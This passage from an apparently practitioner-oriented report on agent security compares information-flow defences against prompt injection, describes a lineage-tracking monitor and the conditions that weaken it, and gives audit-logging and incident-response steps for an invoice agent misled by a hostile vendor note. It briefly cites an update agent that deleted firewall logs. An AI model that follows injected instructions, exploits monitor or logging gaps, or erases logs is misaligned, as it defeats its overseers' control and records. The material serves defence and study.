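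CaMeL can't handle a task whose steps are in untrusted data (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026), such as "Do what the customer asks in this email." It also makes other tasks harder, because it plans without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Adding CaMeL to each agent cut task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

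In a separate test with planted attacks, CaMeL reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from older models, since without CaMeL the attacks never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked only 1.5% of the time on Fable 5. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the hostile text is.

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual agent loop. When a tool returns untrusted data, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, have the quarantined model examine its contents, or open it. Opening it makes the context untrusted, and the software then blocks calls that require a trusted context.

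The quarantined model can also choose its answer from a fixed set, such as "yes" or "no" when asked whether an email requests a meeting. Such an answer can't contain a hostile instruction, so a company might let the agent act on it. But the answer can still be false. An attacker who sends a fake invoice needs only a "yes" when the model is asked whether the invoice is valid, so that answer alone shouldn't be enough to release a payment.

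Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and chat, using the now outdated GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent and never against FIDES with its policies on. But FIDES completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 98.8%. Many of these failures were by design, because the tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, as an invoice agent would need to do every day.

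### Planning around the rules

Instead of failing when a policy blocks a call, an agent can ask a person. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this changes how to judge information-flow control. Companies already ask people to approve consequential calls, so a system that can show that most calls obey the rules saves approvals. They propose two measures of autonomy:

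- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the total number of times the agent needs a person, counted over the tasks it completes.
- **TCR@k** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k such interruptions. TCR@0 is therefore the share it completes without any help.

Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. It tells the planning model the labels on its data and the policy for each tool, and makes the model justify opening an untrusted variable before it does so. The model can then often find a route that doesn't break a rule. These were the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, the strongest model in the study:

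| | Person approves every consequential call | Labels and policies added | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop load | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |
| Tasks completed without a person | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| Tasks completed with any number of interruptions | 72.3% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

Prudentia needed a person about once for every 11 tasks it completed, while the agent that asked about every consequential call needed one about three times for every four tasks. The improvement depends on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia roughly halved the load compared with FIDES, from 36.8 to 19.2. With GPT-4o, it raised the load from 7.8 to 23.8 and completed fewer tasks without help. Part of that rise is due to the measure, which ignores interruptions in failed tasks, so an agent that fails the hard tasks can look more autonomous.

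On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The basic agent averaged between 1.0 and 3.65 approvals per task, and attacks diverted it in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text. An invoice agent has to use what vendors write, so AgentDojo is a better guide to how it would perform.

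Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But a hostile instruction hidden in the email would become trusted too, and the agent could follow it without asking again. Endorsement is probably best kept for texts short enough for a person to read in full.

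Kolluri and colleagues count every attack as stopped partly because they assume that a reviewer would refuse any harmful call referred to them. In the experiments on approval screens, people often failed to refuse such calls. Prudentia therefore seems to reduce how often a company depends on a reviewer, without making the reviewer more reliable. It also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, a task cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for a basic agent with labels, which is still cheap if it saves an employee even a few seconds.

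### A monitor that follows files

CaMeL and FIDES change how an agent plans, but a company can instead leave the agent unchanged and add a separate monitor. Hossain and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on approval screens, built one that records each tool call with its actual arguments and effects, and ignores the agent's explanations. When the agent writes a file, the monitor adds the sources of all the input to the file's lineage, even if the agent may not have used all of that input.

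Before a consequential call, the monitor works out the combined effect of the call and the earlier steps, then compares it with the user's restriction. For the invoice email, it would find that report.csv came from raw rows and that the user allowed only summary totals. The monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are too incomplete to decide, "unknown".

The researchers tested the monitor on 120 harmful and 120 good cases. It detected 107 of the harmful ones, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on the good cases and returned "unknown" for two. They also used it as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, with agents based on two small models:

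| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs that caused harm, without the gate | 52 of 120 | 58 of 120 |
| Attacked runs that caused harm, with the gate | 6 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Good runs completed, without the gate | 104 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Good runs completed, with the gate | 100 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented nearly 90% of the harm but lost four good runs with each model. It added about 24 milliseconds per check and needed no extra language model calls. This is a very good result, although the tests used only 24 attack scenarios with repeated variations, and the same researchers designed the scenarios and the monitor.

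The monitor found 95.0% of violations that were visible in a single call and 86.2% of those that built up over several steps. Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of it to see which ones mattered for these cumulative violations:

| Condition | Cumulative violations detected | Harmful runs with Llama, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 86.2% | 6 |
| Adaptive attacks, fixed in advance | 75.0% | 12 |
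| Incomplete records | 63.8% | 8 |
| No links between files and their sources | 60.0% | 18 |
| No comparison with the user's restriction | 37.5% | 27 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 20.0% | 31 |

Incomplete records greatly reduced detection but led to only two more harmful runs, because the gate also blocked the unknown cases. This blocking interfered with ordinary work, and the agent completed 76.7% of its good runs, down from 83.3% with complete records. If a company's tools provide incomplete records, its gate could therefore be fairly safe but block enough ordinary work that staff soon want to switch it off.

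The user's restriction mattered more than the file links. Without it, the monitor could only warn about sensitive actions in general, and its false alerts rose from five to 15. To get the full benefit, a company needs users to state their limits clearly, as the invoice user did with "summary totals only".

### When harmful actions are rare

In the test, 107 of the monitor's 112 alerts were correct, or 95.5%, but half the cases were harmful. Suppose instead that a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and that the monitor's error rates stay the same:

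| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful actions | 89 | 11 |
| 99,900 good actions | 4,163 | 95,737 |

As with reviewers' refusals and messages held by DLP, most alerts are wrong when harm is rare, and only about 2% are now correct. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor detects and f the share of good actions that set off a false alert, the share of alerts that are correct is

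p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

With p = 0.001, d = 0.892 and f = 0.042, this is about 2.1%.

If the gate blocked every action that raised an alert, the company would lose about 47 good actions for each harmful one it stopped. Having a person review the alerts instead would take about 39 hours with the consequence screen, compared with more than 900 hours to review every action. At the error rates from the experiment, reviewers would stop about 68 of the 100 harmful actions and wrongly refuse about 590 good ones, though in practice they would probably catch fewer harmful actions.

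These figures are rough because five false alerts in 120 cases is a small sample. The actual false-alert rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 9%, in which case about 1% to 5% of alerts would be correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the monitor would have to raise a false alert on only about one in 1,100 good actions. Showing that it does so would take more than 3,000 good test cases without a false alert.

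Checking fewer actions helps much more. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 actions send anything outside the company, and all the harmful ones are among them, a monitor that checks only those 5,000 would raise about 204 false alerts, and about 30% of its alerts would be correct. Many false alerts may also share a cause, such as a legitimate monthly report that sets off the same alert each time. A company could remove many of them by correcting a single rule.

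### Labels that spread

Labels only become stricter as data moves, so after enough steps almost all data is labelled confidential, untrusted or both. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels can no longer be used to tell data apart. An agent that reads a stranger's email early in a session could need approval for every payment until the session ends.

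*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels spread among groups of agents. Fewer calls became restricted when agents passed data directly to the agents that needed it instead of through a central coordinator. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents, such as one that handled all the banking, also helped. Using more agents reduced the spread further but created more connections to monitor. No arrangement prevented label creep completely, so companies would still need declassification. The simulation used no language models, so it's a better guide to arranging agents than to how much work a real company would lose.

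Software could also drop labels from inputs that the model didn't use. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined calls to language models in open-source programs and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output. Their tool measures how strongly the model attended to each input while writing its answer. When they set it to miss about 1% of real connections, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels.

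This method is useful but limited, because at least 86% of inputs affected the output and have to keep their labels. The 1% miss rate holds only if new calls resemble those used to set up the tool. An attacker has good reason to write text unlike those calls, so a company shouldn't rely on this method alone to remove the label from a customer list.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strict inheritance rule but gives a blocked agent approved ways to continue. The agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read an untrusted document, get back one answer from a fixed list, and discard the copy. It can also run a registered program that removes the sensitive parts, or get permission for that one call. In tests on simulated business tasks and a security benchmark, agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The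 copy can still choose a false answer from the list, so the company has to decide what an answer may trigger.

### Writing policies and labelling tools

Someone has to decide what each tool's results mean and what each tool may receive. To connect a new tool server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a company has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from inputs to outputs, and write or choose a policy. An agent with 40 tools needs 40 sets of decisions, and each may need revision when a supplier changes a tool.

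Policies that check one call at a time also can't express some rules. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent must close or escalate a security incident before it finishes. Their extension to CaMeL checks the whole program before any tool runs, so it can reject a plan that leaves out that step or a required approval. It may also reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops to check them.

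Many tools report no labels, so it matters a great deal how a system treats unlabelled data by default. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) states that FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the tool that reads vendors' mail, the agent could act on a hostile note as if the company had written it. APPA treats such data as unknown and refuses a sensitive call if nothing can establish the label. This is much safer, but it will block more work at first.

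Labels can also be too coarse. GitHub's tool server can now label everything in a private project as trusted. If an employee pastes an email from a customer into a private project, the customer's text is labeled as trusted too.

### What the guarantees assume

The software can guarantee only that each call obeys the policies for the data as labeled. If someone mislabels the ledger as public, the agent is allowed to send it to anyone. Information-flow control also needs network limits to block any routes out that it doesn't monitor.

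CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia assume that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trustworthy. In the exercise at Anthropic where an employee ran a malicious prompt, the instruction came from the user, so it would have counted as trusted. The permitted-flow policy could still have kept the credentials from leaving, but only if they were labeled confidential and the company applied the policy to every message. The labels also don't prevent an agent from misunderstanding what the user wants. The gym cancellation followed from a trusted request and could have passed both policies.

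FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but it doesn't fully cover what others can infer from the agent's actions. If an agent orders extra stock only when confidential sales figures are high, the supplier learns something about sales without receiving any figures. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a similar problem with untrusted data, where an agent runs a tool only if an email contains the word "urgent". The email's author then controls whether the tool runs, although none of the email's text appears in the call. Costa and colleagues deliberately left such flows out, because blocking them all would stop nearly every outside action after an agent had read something confidential.

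The guarantee also doesn't automatically carry over from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that when one CaMeL agent puts untrusted text into its request to a second, the second treats that text as an instruction from its own user. They fixed this by sending the data, with its tags attached, separately from the instructions. Similarly, a label protects raw rows in a shared folder only if the first agent's software saves it with the file and the marketing agent's software reads and enforces it. Microsoft's Agent 365 would not meet the first condition, because new files don't inherit the labels of their sources.

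## What an audit log has to record

Suppose the auditor reports that report.csv contains raw invoice rows instead of the summary totals. The company has to find out how the rows got into the file, who approved the email and whether the same thing has happened before. A good audit log lets someone who wasn't there answer these questions without relying on the agent's own account. Automated checks need good records too. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues detected far fewer cumulative violations when its records were incomplete.

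### From questions to fields

A company can work out what to log from the questions an investigator would ask:

| Question | Fields to record |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom? | Agent, user and the account the agent used |
| What authority did the agent have? | User's request, delegated permissions and their expiry |
| Which setup produced the action? | Exact versions of the model, standing instructions and tools |
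| What did the agent do? | Tool, full arguments and a fingerprint of each file |
| What had the agent read? | Identifier and version of each message, record and file |
| Which rules applied? | Policy version, decision and reason |
| Who approved the action? | Approver, time, decision and a copy of the approval screen |
| What was the result? | Outcome or error, with the receiving system's reference number |
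| Which steps belong together? | Identifiers for the run, this step and the step that led to it |

The log has to identify both the agent and the user, because the agent may be working through the user's account. When one agent passes work to another, the log also has to record each grant of authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise against letting agents delegate without approval unless each grant has an expiry time and the software records the whole chain of grants.

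An audit log has to record the versions of the model and the standing instructions, which are easy to leave out because they seem obvious when the agent runs. By the time of an investigation, the supplier may have updated the model and an employee may have rewritten the instructions. Rerunning the task is a poor substitute for a record of what the agent did, because the agent could act differently even with identical versions.

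The copy of the approval screen helps the company choose the right fix. If the finance manager saw only the auditor's name and the file name, the company needs a better screen. If the manager saw the raw rows and still approved, a new screen may not help.

The software should pass the run's identifier to every tool and store the reference number that each tool returns. Otherwise an investigator has to match entries by time, which is guesswork if several agents were sending email in the same minute.

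The agent's software should write one log entry before a call runs and another afterwards. If a server crashes just after sending an email, the first entry shows that the software was about to send it. When the log is unavailable, the software should block payments, outside email and deletions until it can record them again. Refused and failed calls need entries as well, because they may be the only sign of an attack that didn't work.

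### One completed record

Here is how the completed record of the invoice agent's email might look, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:41:07 UTC |
| Run and step | Run 4821, step 9, following step 8 |
| Agent and account | Invoice agent, version 14, using its own account |
| User | Employee 2071, accounts clerk |
| Authority | Request at 10:02 to send the auditor only summary totals; rights to read invoices and email the auditor, expiring at 18:00 |
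| Setup | Exact model version; standing instructions, version 31; email tool, version 6 |
| Tool and arguments | Send email; auditor's full address; subject and message; report.csv, fingerprint 9c41… |
| Data read | October invoices at step 3; vendor's message 7730 at step 5 |
| Source of attachment | Raw invoice rows, copied at step 6 |
| Policy decision | Recipient allowed; outside email held for approval under policy version 12 |
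| Approval | Employee 1140, finance manager, approved at 10:40:52; saw the tool, recipient and file name; copy of screen stored |
| Result | Mail server accepted message 58213 |

An investigator can see from this record that the attachment came from raw rows, that the user had asked for totals, and that the approval screen didn't show the file's contents. The record also shows that the agent read the vendor's message one step before it copied the rows. That order suggests the message may have caused the copying but doesn't prove it, since the agent might have made the same mistake anyway. The record includes the message's identifier because the investigator needs to read the message itself.

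### The model's reasoning, the trace and system logs

Many models produce text explaining what they are about to do. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for government agents to produce "transparent, auditable reasoning logs", and the joint guidance from the six cyber agencies lists internal reasoning among the things to monitor. This text can be a useful clue, for example if it repeats an instruction from the vendor's message. But it is no more reliable in a log than on an approval screen, so the software should store it separately from the facts about what ran.

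A trace is the agent software's own record of each step, including the proposed calls, their arguments and their results. It doesn't depend on the model describing its actions honestly, but it covers only what passes through that software. If the agent runs a script that sends an email directly, the trace may show that the script ran but not that it sent an email. The cyber agencies warn that tools may act outside the boundary a company monitors.

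The mail, file and customer systems keep their own logs, which can fill that gap. For example, Google (2024) says that Google Drive logs every file its AI assistant, Gemini, opens to answer a user's question. *Updates to Gmail log events* (Google, 2025) describes a similar entry for each email that Gemini reads. The system that held the data writes these entries, so they remain useful even if the agent's software fails to record the access.

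A mail server usually has no record that the user asked for totals only, so its log can't replace the trace. It may also have no record that an agent was involved. In Google's Workspace Studio, where employees build agents called flows without programming, a flow acts on its owner's behalf. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced in August that the Gmail and Drive logs would add the flow's identifier to entries for actions such as sending an email or editing a file. At launch this applied only to newly created flows, so a company with older ones would have to recreate them or wait for Google to add support.

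A company should keep the system logs separate from the agent's trace and regularly compare the two. If the mail server's log lists 41 messages from the invoice agent's account and the trace lists 40, then either the trace is incomplete or something else is sending email through the account. The comparison is much less useful if the same software, administrator or attacker can change both records.

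The agent should have no way to change or delete any log. An approval gate for deletions would help in a case like that of the update agent that cleaned up the firewall logs, but withholding the permission is safer. The agent's software can send entries to a separate logging service through an account that can only add them. The agent's tools, including any that run scripts, must not be able to use the logging service's administrator credentials.

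### The joint guidance on logging

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend putting agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs. They also advise organisations to:

- log every use of a tool, with its results in a form people can read;
- record which sources the agent consulted and what it retrieved;
- log changes to identities and permissions;
- keep a unified log of exchanges between agents;
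- use several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

The unified log is especially useful when several agents share a job. In one of the agencies' scenarios, agents that plan, retrieve and act together make an error while approving payments or updating records. Each agent has only part of the history, so it is hard to tell which one caused the error.

The guidance doesn't list exact fields or set a retention period. It also calls for logging a lot at once, including internal reasoning, memory and all agent operations. For most companies, complete records of consequential tool calls and the data behind them should come before a full transcript of the agent's reasoning.

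### What three products leave out by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software produces for monitoring. It has conventions for AI agents, so that monitoring tools from different suppliers can read the same fields. Microsoft Purview and Google Workspace Studio instead provide finished logs for their own products. The OpenTelemetry entries below follow the April 2026 conventions:

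| Information | OpenTelemetry | Purview, Copilot records | Workspace Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identifier, name and version | Identifier, name and version | Identifier and name |
| User | No AI-specific field | Yes | Flow's owner |
| Model | Name | Name and version | Not listed |
| Prompt text | Only if switched on | Message identifier only | Not listed |
| Tool arguments | Only if switched on | No common field | Not listed |
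| Data read | Retrieved documents, only if switched on | Files, emails and other resources, with labels | In separate Gmail and Drive logs |
| Policy decision | No AI-specific field | Details when a policy restricts access | An entry when a policy blocks a step |
| Approval | No AI-specific field | No common field | "True" or blank |

Under the defaults in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the invoice record would show that the agent had used the email tool, but not the recipient or the attachment. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also makes the standing instructions and chat history optional. These defaults suit engineers diagnosing a slow agent, and they keep private text out of ordinary monitoring systems. An investigator needs the optional fields and extra ones for the user, the policy decision and the approver.

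Monitoring systems can also save space by keeping only a sample of their records. Sampling works for measuring average speed but not for an audit log, because the record of a harmful email could be among those discarded. According to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the conventions still had "Development" status in April and have since moved to a separate repository, so a company should check the version it uses before relying on these defaults.

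Purview's Copilot records are better at showing what the assistant read. Microsoft lists fields for each resource's identifier, its sensitivity label and whether the assistant read or changed it. Another field marks resources where Microsoft's software detected prompt injection. If the detector recognised the hostile text in the vendor's note, an investigator could use this field to go straight to the note.

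The record contains identifiers for the prompt and the answer, but not their text. Microsoft stores the text in a user's mailbox and says a separate Purview tool "attempts to retrieve" it. The identifiers won't be much help if a retention policy has already deleted the text. In Agent 365, auditing also covers agents' calls to tools and to other agents, but the retention policies and the search tool for legal evidence cover only exchanges between agents and people, according to Microsoft's documentation.

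Google's *Workspace Studio log events* lists an identifier for each run and entries for the start and end of each step, which makes the order of events easy to follow. The approval field is much less informative. "True" means a user approved the action, but a blank could mean the user refused, never answered or never received a request. The list has no field for who approved the action or what they saw.

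Gemini's own log records less detail when an employee uses Gemini without a flow. According to Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events*, each entry gives the kind of action (such as summarising a file), the application, a general category and the feature used. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* adds the user, time and device, but lists no field for the file or the prompt. To identify the file, an investigator would have to match the entry to one in Drive's log by user and time.

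Companies that build agents on Google Cloud also have to turn on logging of data access. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* explains that logs of configuration changes are always on, while logs of reading and writing user data are off by default. With the defaults, a company could find out who changed an agent but not what data the agent read.

### Testing whether the log is complete

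Microsoft 365 Copilot could read some files without creating an audit entry until Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025, as the security training company Pistachio reported in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. To find gaps like this, a company has to perform known actions and check that the entries appear, because the list of fields doesn't show which actions go unrecorded.

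Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test. Researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, created an agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the log entries. Entries were missing for four kinds of change that Microsoft had documented as logged, including removing the agent's sign-in requirement and turning off the log of its conversations. Someone with editing rights could have made both of those changes without leaving a record, then opened the agent to outsiders.

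Microsoft fixed all four by early October 2025, but by November two had stopped appearing consistently. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. One successful test is not enough, so a company could run a harmless version of the test every week with a fake file, a test recipient and a planned refusal, and raise an alert if any expected entry is missing.

### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

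A company may also need to show that nobody has altered the log since the incident. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it. If e_i is entry number i and H is the function that computes fingerprints, then

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i).

The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. For three entries from the invoice run, the software computes h_1 from h_0 and the first entry, h_2 from h_1 and the second, and h_3 from h_2 and the third. Suppose someone later changes "raw rows" to "summary totals" in the second entry. The fingerprints here are shortened and invented:

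| Entry | Original event | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_1 | Agent reads vendor's message 7730 | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| e_2 | Agent copies raw rows into report.csv | b803 | 27d9 |
| e_3 | Agent emails report.csv to the auditor | 5e6c | c140 |

The second fingerprint no longer matches, so the change is visible. Replacing b803 with 27d9 wouldn't hide it, because the third fingerprint would still be wrong. To hide the change, the person would have to recompute every fingerprint from the changed entry to the end of the log.

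Anyone who can write to the whole log can do that, since the calculation is quick and needs no secret. They could also delete the last entry, because the first two would still form a valid chain. To detect either change, the company needs to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint where the log's administrators can't alter it, such as with an outside auditor. If it sends a copy every hour, someone could still rewrite the entries added since the last copy without being noticed, but not earlier ones.

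A hash chain can't reveal an event the software never recorded. If a script sends an email and nothing logs it, every hash will still match. The chain also preserves a false entry just as well as a true one. It therefore works best alongside the mail server's independent log, which can show that an email is missing from the agent's trace.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let people monitor how the system works. Providers and organisations using these systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

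The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law.

Many business agents, such as one that reconciles supplier invoices, normally fall outside the high-risk class, but an agent that ranks job applicants is normally in it. Both could use the same model and email tool, so a company should classify each agent by what it does. Accounting, employment or data protection law may still require records for agents outside the class.

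Default retention periods can be slightly too short for the Act. Purview keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with Microsoft's E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). Google's log of Gemini use also goes back at most 180 days. Six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days, so a company relying on either 180-day log to meet the Act's six-month requirement would have to export the records before they expired.

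### Volume and cost

Agent logs can grow surprisingly fast because the model rereads nearly the same text at every step. Suppose a run has 50 steps and each adds 8 kilobytes of text. Saving the whole block at every step would take

8 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 10,200 kilobytes,

or about 10 megabytes. Saving only the new text would take 400 kilobytes. At 1,000 runs a day, that is the difference between about 10 gigabytes and 0.4. The smaller log can still reproduce what the model saw, provided that it also records when the software shortened or removed earlier text. The cyber agencies recommend storage-efficient logging for the same reason, noting that much of what agents generate is repetitive.

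Businesses may have to pay for audit logging as well as storage. Microsoft includes audit logs for its own AI products in its standard service but charges by the number of records for other companies' AI applications. Staff also need time to combine records that are stored separately. Google Cloud's method for analysing Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for companies, puts prompts, answers, user activity and two kinds of audit record into five separate tables, according to *Google Cloud links Gemini Enterprise logs to BigQuery* (Mitchell, 2026).

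A company that needs to save money can delete the full text of routine steps sooner, but it should keep the identifiers of everything the agent read, even if it seemed harmless. Without the entry for the vendor's note, the invoice record would show a strange email with no likely cause.

### Personal data and secrets in the log

The fields that help an investigator most are also the most sensitive. Full tool-call arguments can contain customers' messages, bank details and confidential attachments, and OpenTelemetry warns that several of its optional fields may hold sensitive information. If the whole IT department can search the log, copying ledger rows into it could expose data that the company protects in the ledger itself.

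Passwords and access tokens shouldn't be in the log. The software can remove them before writing an entry and keep only a reference to the credential that the agent used. For other sensitive text, the main log can hold an identifier and a fingerprint, while the text goes into encrypted storage that only a few investigators can open. The company should log their access too.

Separate storage also makes deletion easier. EU data protection law generally requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, but deleting a customer's message from a hash chain would break the chain. If the chain contains only the message's fingerprint, the company can delete the text and the chain will stay intact.

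A fingerprint can still reveal the text it came from. Someone who suspects that an entry contains one of 10,000 known account numbers can compute the fingerprint of each and look for a match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before computing the fingerprint, storing that value with the text and deleting both together.

A company that deletes everything early can't reconstruct slow-moving incidents. Meta discovered the Instagram account seizures 44 days after they began, so a log that kept entries for only 30 days would have lost the first two weeks. A company could reasonably keep the record of who did what for a year or more and delete most of the message text after a few months, unless investigators still need it.

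## Using the log after an incident

A company that discovers a leak has to work out what the agent did and who is affected, often while the agent is still running. How well it does this depends heavily on preparation. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025) treats incident response as part of ordinary risk management. This guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers security incidents in general. It describes all six functions of NIST's security framework as vital to incident response: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

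Preparing for an incident involving an agent means deciding who may pause it and checking that the log contains what an investigator will need. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an agent's compromise.

### Reconstructing the invoice leak

Suppose the auditor reports the raw invoice rows two days after the agent sent them. Nothing inside the company raised an alert because the tool and the recipient were both permitted. The investigator first needs the identifier of the email the auditor received, which leads to the mail server's entry and then to run 4821. Without that identifier, the investigator would have to match entries by time.

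The investigator can then put together a timeline, with invented details here:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November, 16:20 | Vendor's message 7730 arrives | Mail server's log |
| 3 November, 10:02 | Accounts clerk asks for summary totals only | Agent's trace |
| 10:09 | Agent reads message 7730 | Trace and mail server's log |
| 10:10 | Agent copies raw rows into report.csv | Trace |
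| 10:40 | Finance manager approves the email | Approval record |
| 10:41 | Mail server accepts the email | Mail server's log |
| 5 November, 09:15 | Auditor reports the raw rows | Auditor's email |

Timestamps alone can give the wrong order, because computers' clocks differ. If the mail server's clock were two minutes slow, the email would seem to have gone out before the manager approved it. Investigators can establish the correct order from the identifiers for each run and step.

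The company can test whether the vendor's note caused the copying by repeating the task in an isolated copy of the system, ten times with the note and ten times without it. If the agent copies the raw rows in eight runs with the note and in none without it, the note is very probably the cause. If the supplier has withdrawn the model version the agent used, the company can learn only how a newer version behaves.

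The investigator asks for the attachment and compares its fingerprint with the one in the log to establish what data the auditor received. Say the file has 312 rows about 46 suppliers, nine of them sole traders whose bank details are personal data. If the auditor had already deleted the file and the log contained only its name, the company might have to assume that the agent had sent everything it could read. A fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. The company's records can't show whether the auditor forwarded the email, so someone has to ask the auditor.

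### Finding the other runs

The investigator next searches the log for every run that read message 7730. Perhaps there are six: run 4821, four in which the agent ignored the note, and one in which it saved raw rows to a file in a shared folder. Nobody had noticed that last run. The company now needs the folder's access log to find out which people and agents opened the file.

Without a record of what each run read, staff would have to check every run since the message arrived, or nearly 3,000 runs at 1,000 a day.

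A search for one message can still miss some cases. The vendor may have sent the same text in several emails, so the investigator should also search by sender and wording. Some agents also save notes for later runs in a long-term memory. If the agent saved the instruction there, a later run could follow it without opening the email. To find those runs, the company needs a record of each change to the memory and the source of the new text.

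### Containing the agent

The company should contain the agent as soon as it suspects a problem, before it finishes the investigation. The usual order is:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the logs, the agent's current context and memory, the files involved and the vendor's message to storage that no agent can reach.
2. **Pause the agent.** They stop its current and scheduled runs and freeze any calls waiting for approval. Pausing is better than shutting down, which can erase the context of a run in progress.
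3. **Revoke its credentials.** A pause doesn't stop an attacker who has copied the agent's access token. The company also has to revoke tokens held by connected tools.
4. **Remove the hostile text.** Copies may remain in mailboxes, files, search indexes, summaries and memory. If the agent restarts too early, it may read the note again.

Copying the evidence comes first because later steps can change or destroy it, but this shouldn't delay containment while data is still leaving. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which examines agents that an attacker has compromised in advance, puts containment first. Its initial measures include revoking credentials, blocking outbound traffic, stopping automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also recommends isolating the agent immediately and taking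 snapshots as part of that step.

These recommendations are compatible if the company prepares well. Blocking outbound traffic destroys very little evidence, so staff can do it immediately and then make their copies. If the logs are already in a separate service, staff only need to copy the agent's context, memory and working files. In the invoice case, the email went out two days ago, so taking a few minutes to copy these would do almost no harm.

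Removing the hostile text is the least certain step. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends rebuilding each memory, index and configuration from a protected source that the company knows to be good. Restored agents must also not synchronise with agents that still hold the hostile text. *Agents of Chaos*, a survey from November 2026, still lists cleaning up poisoned memory as a direction for research, so companies have no well-tested method.

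Software can automate part of the response. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that checks after each step whether the agent has caused an incident. If it has, the agent follows instructions to stop the harm and restore a safe state, then helps write a rule against similar plans. This could quickly reverse a bad database change, but the check runs after the step, so it would come too late to stop an email.

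Before restarting the invoice agent, the company should give it the vendor's note again in an isolated environment. It should check separately whether the agent still copies the rows and, if it does, whether the software blocks the email. *SoK* recommends keeping such a case as a permanent test, which would also show whether a later model or a change to the tools had brought the problem back.

### What the company can undo

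| Action | What staff can do | What they can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Changed record | Restore the old value, if a log or backup kept it | Decisions already made from the wrong value |
| Deleted data | Restore a backup | Changes made since the backup |
| Shared link | Close the link | Copies that people have downloaded |
| Leaked password or key | Replace it | Anything an attacker did while it worked |
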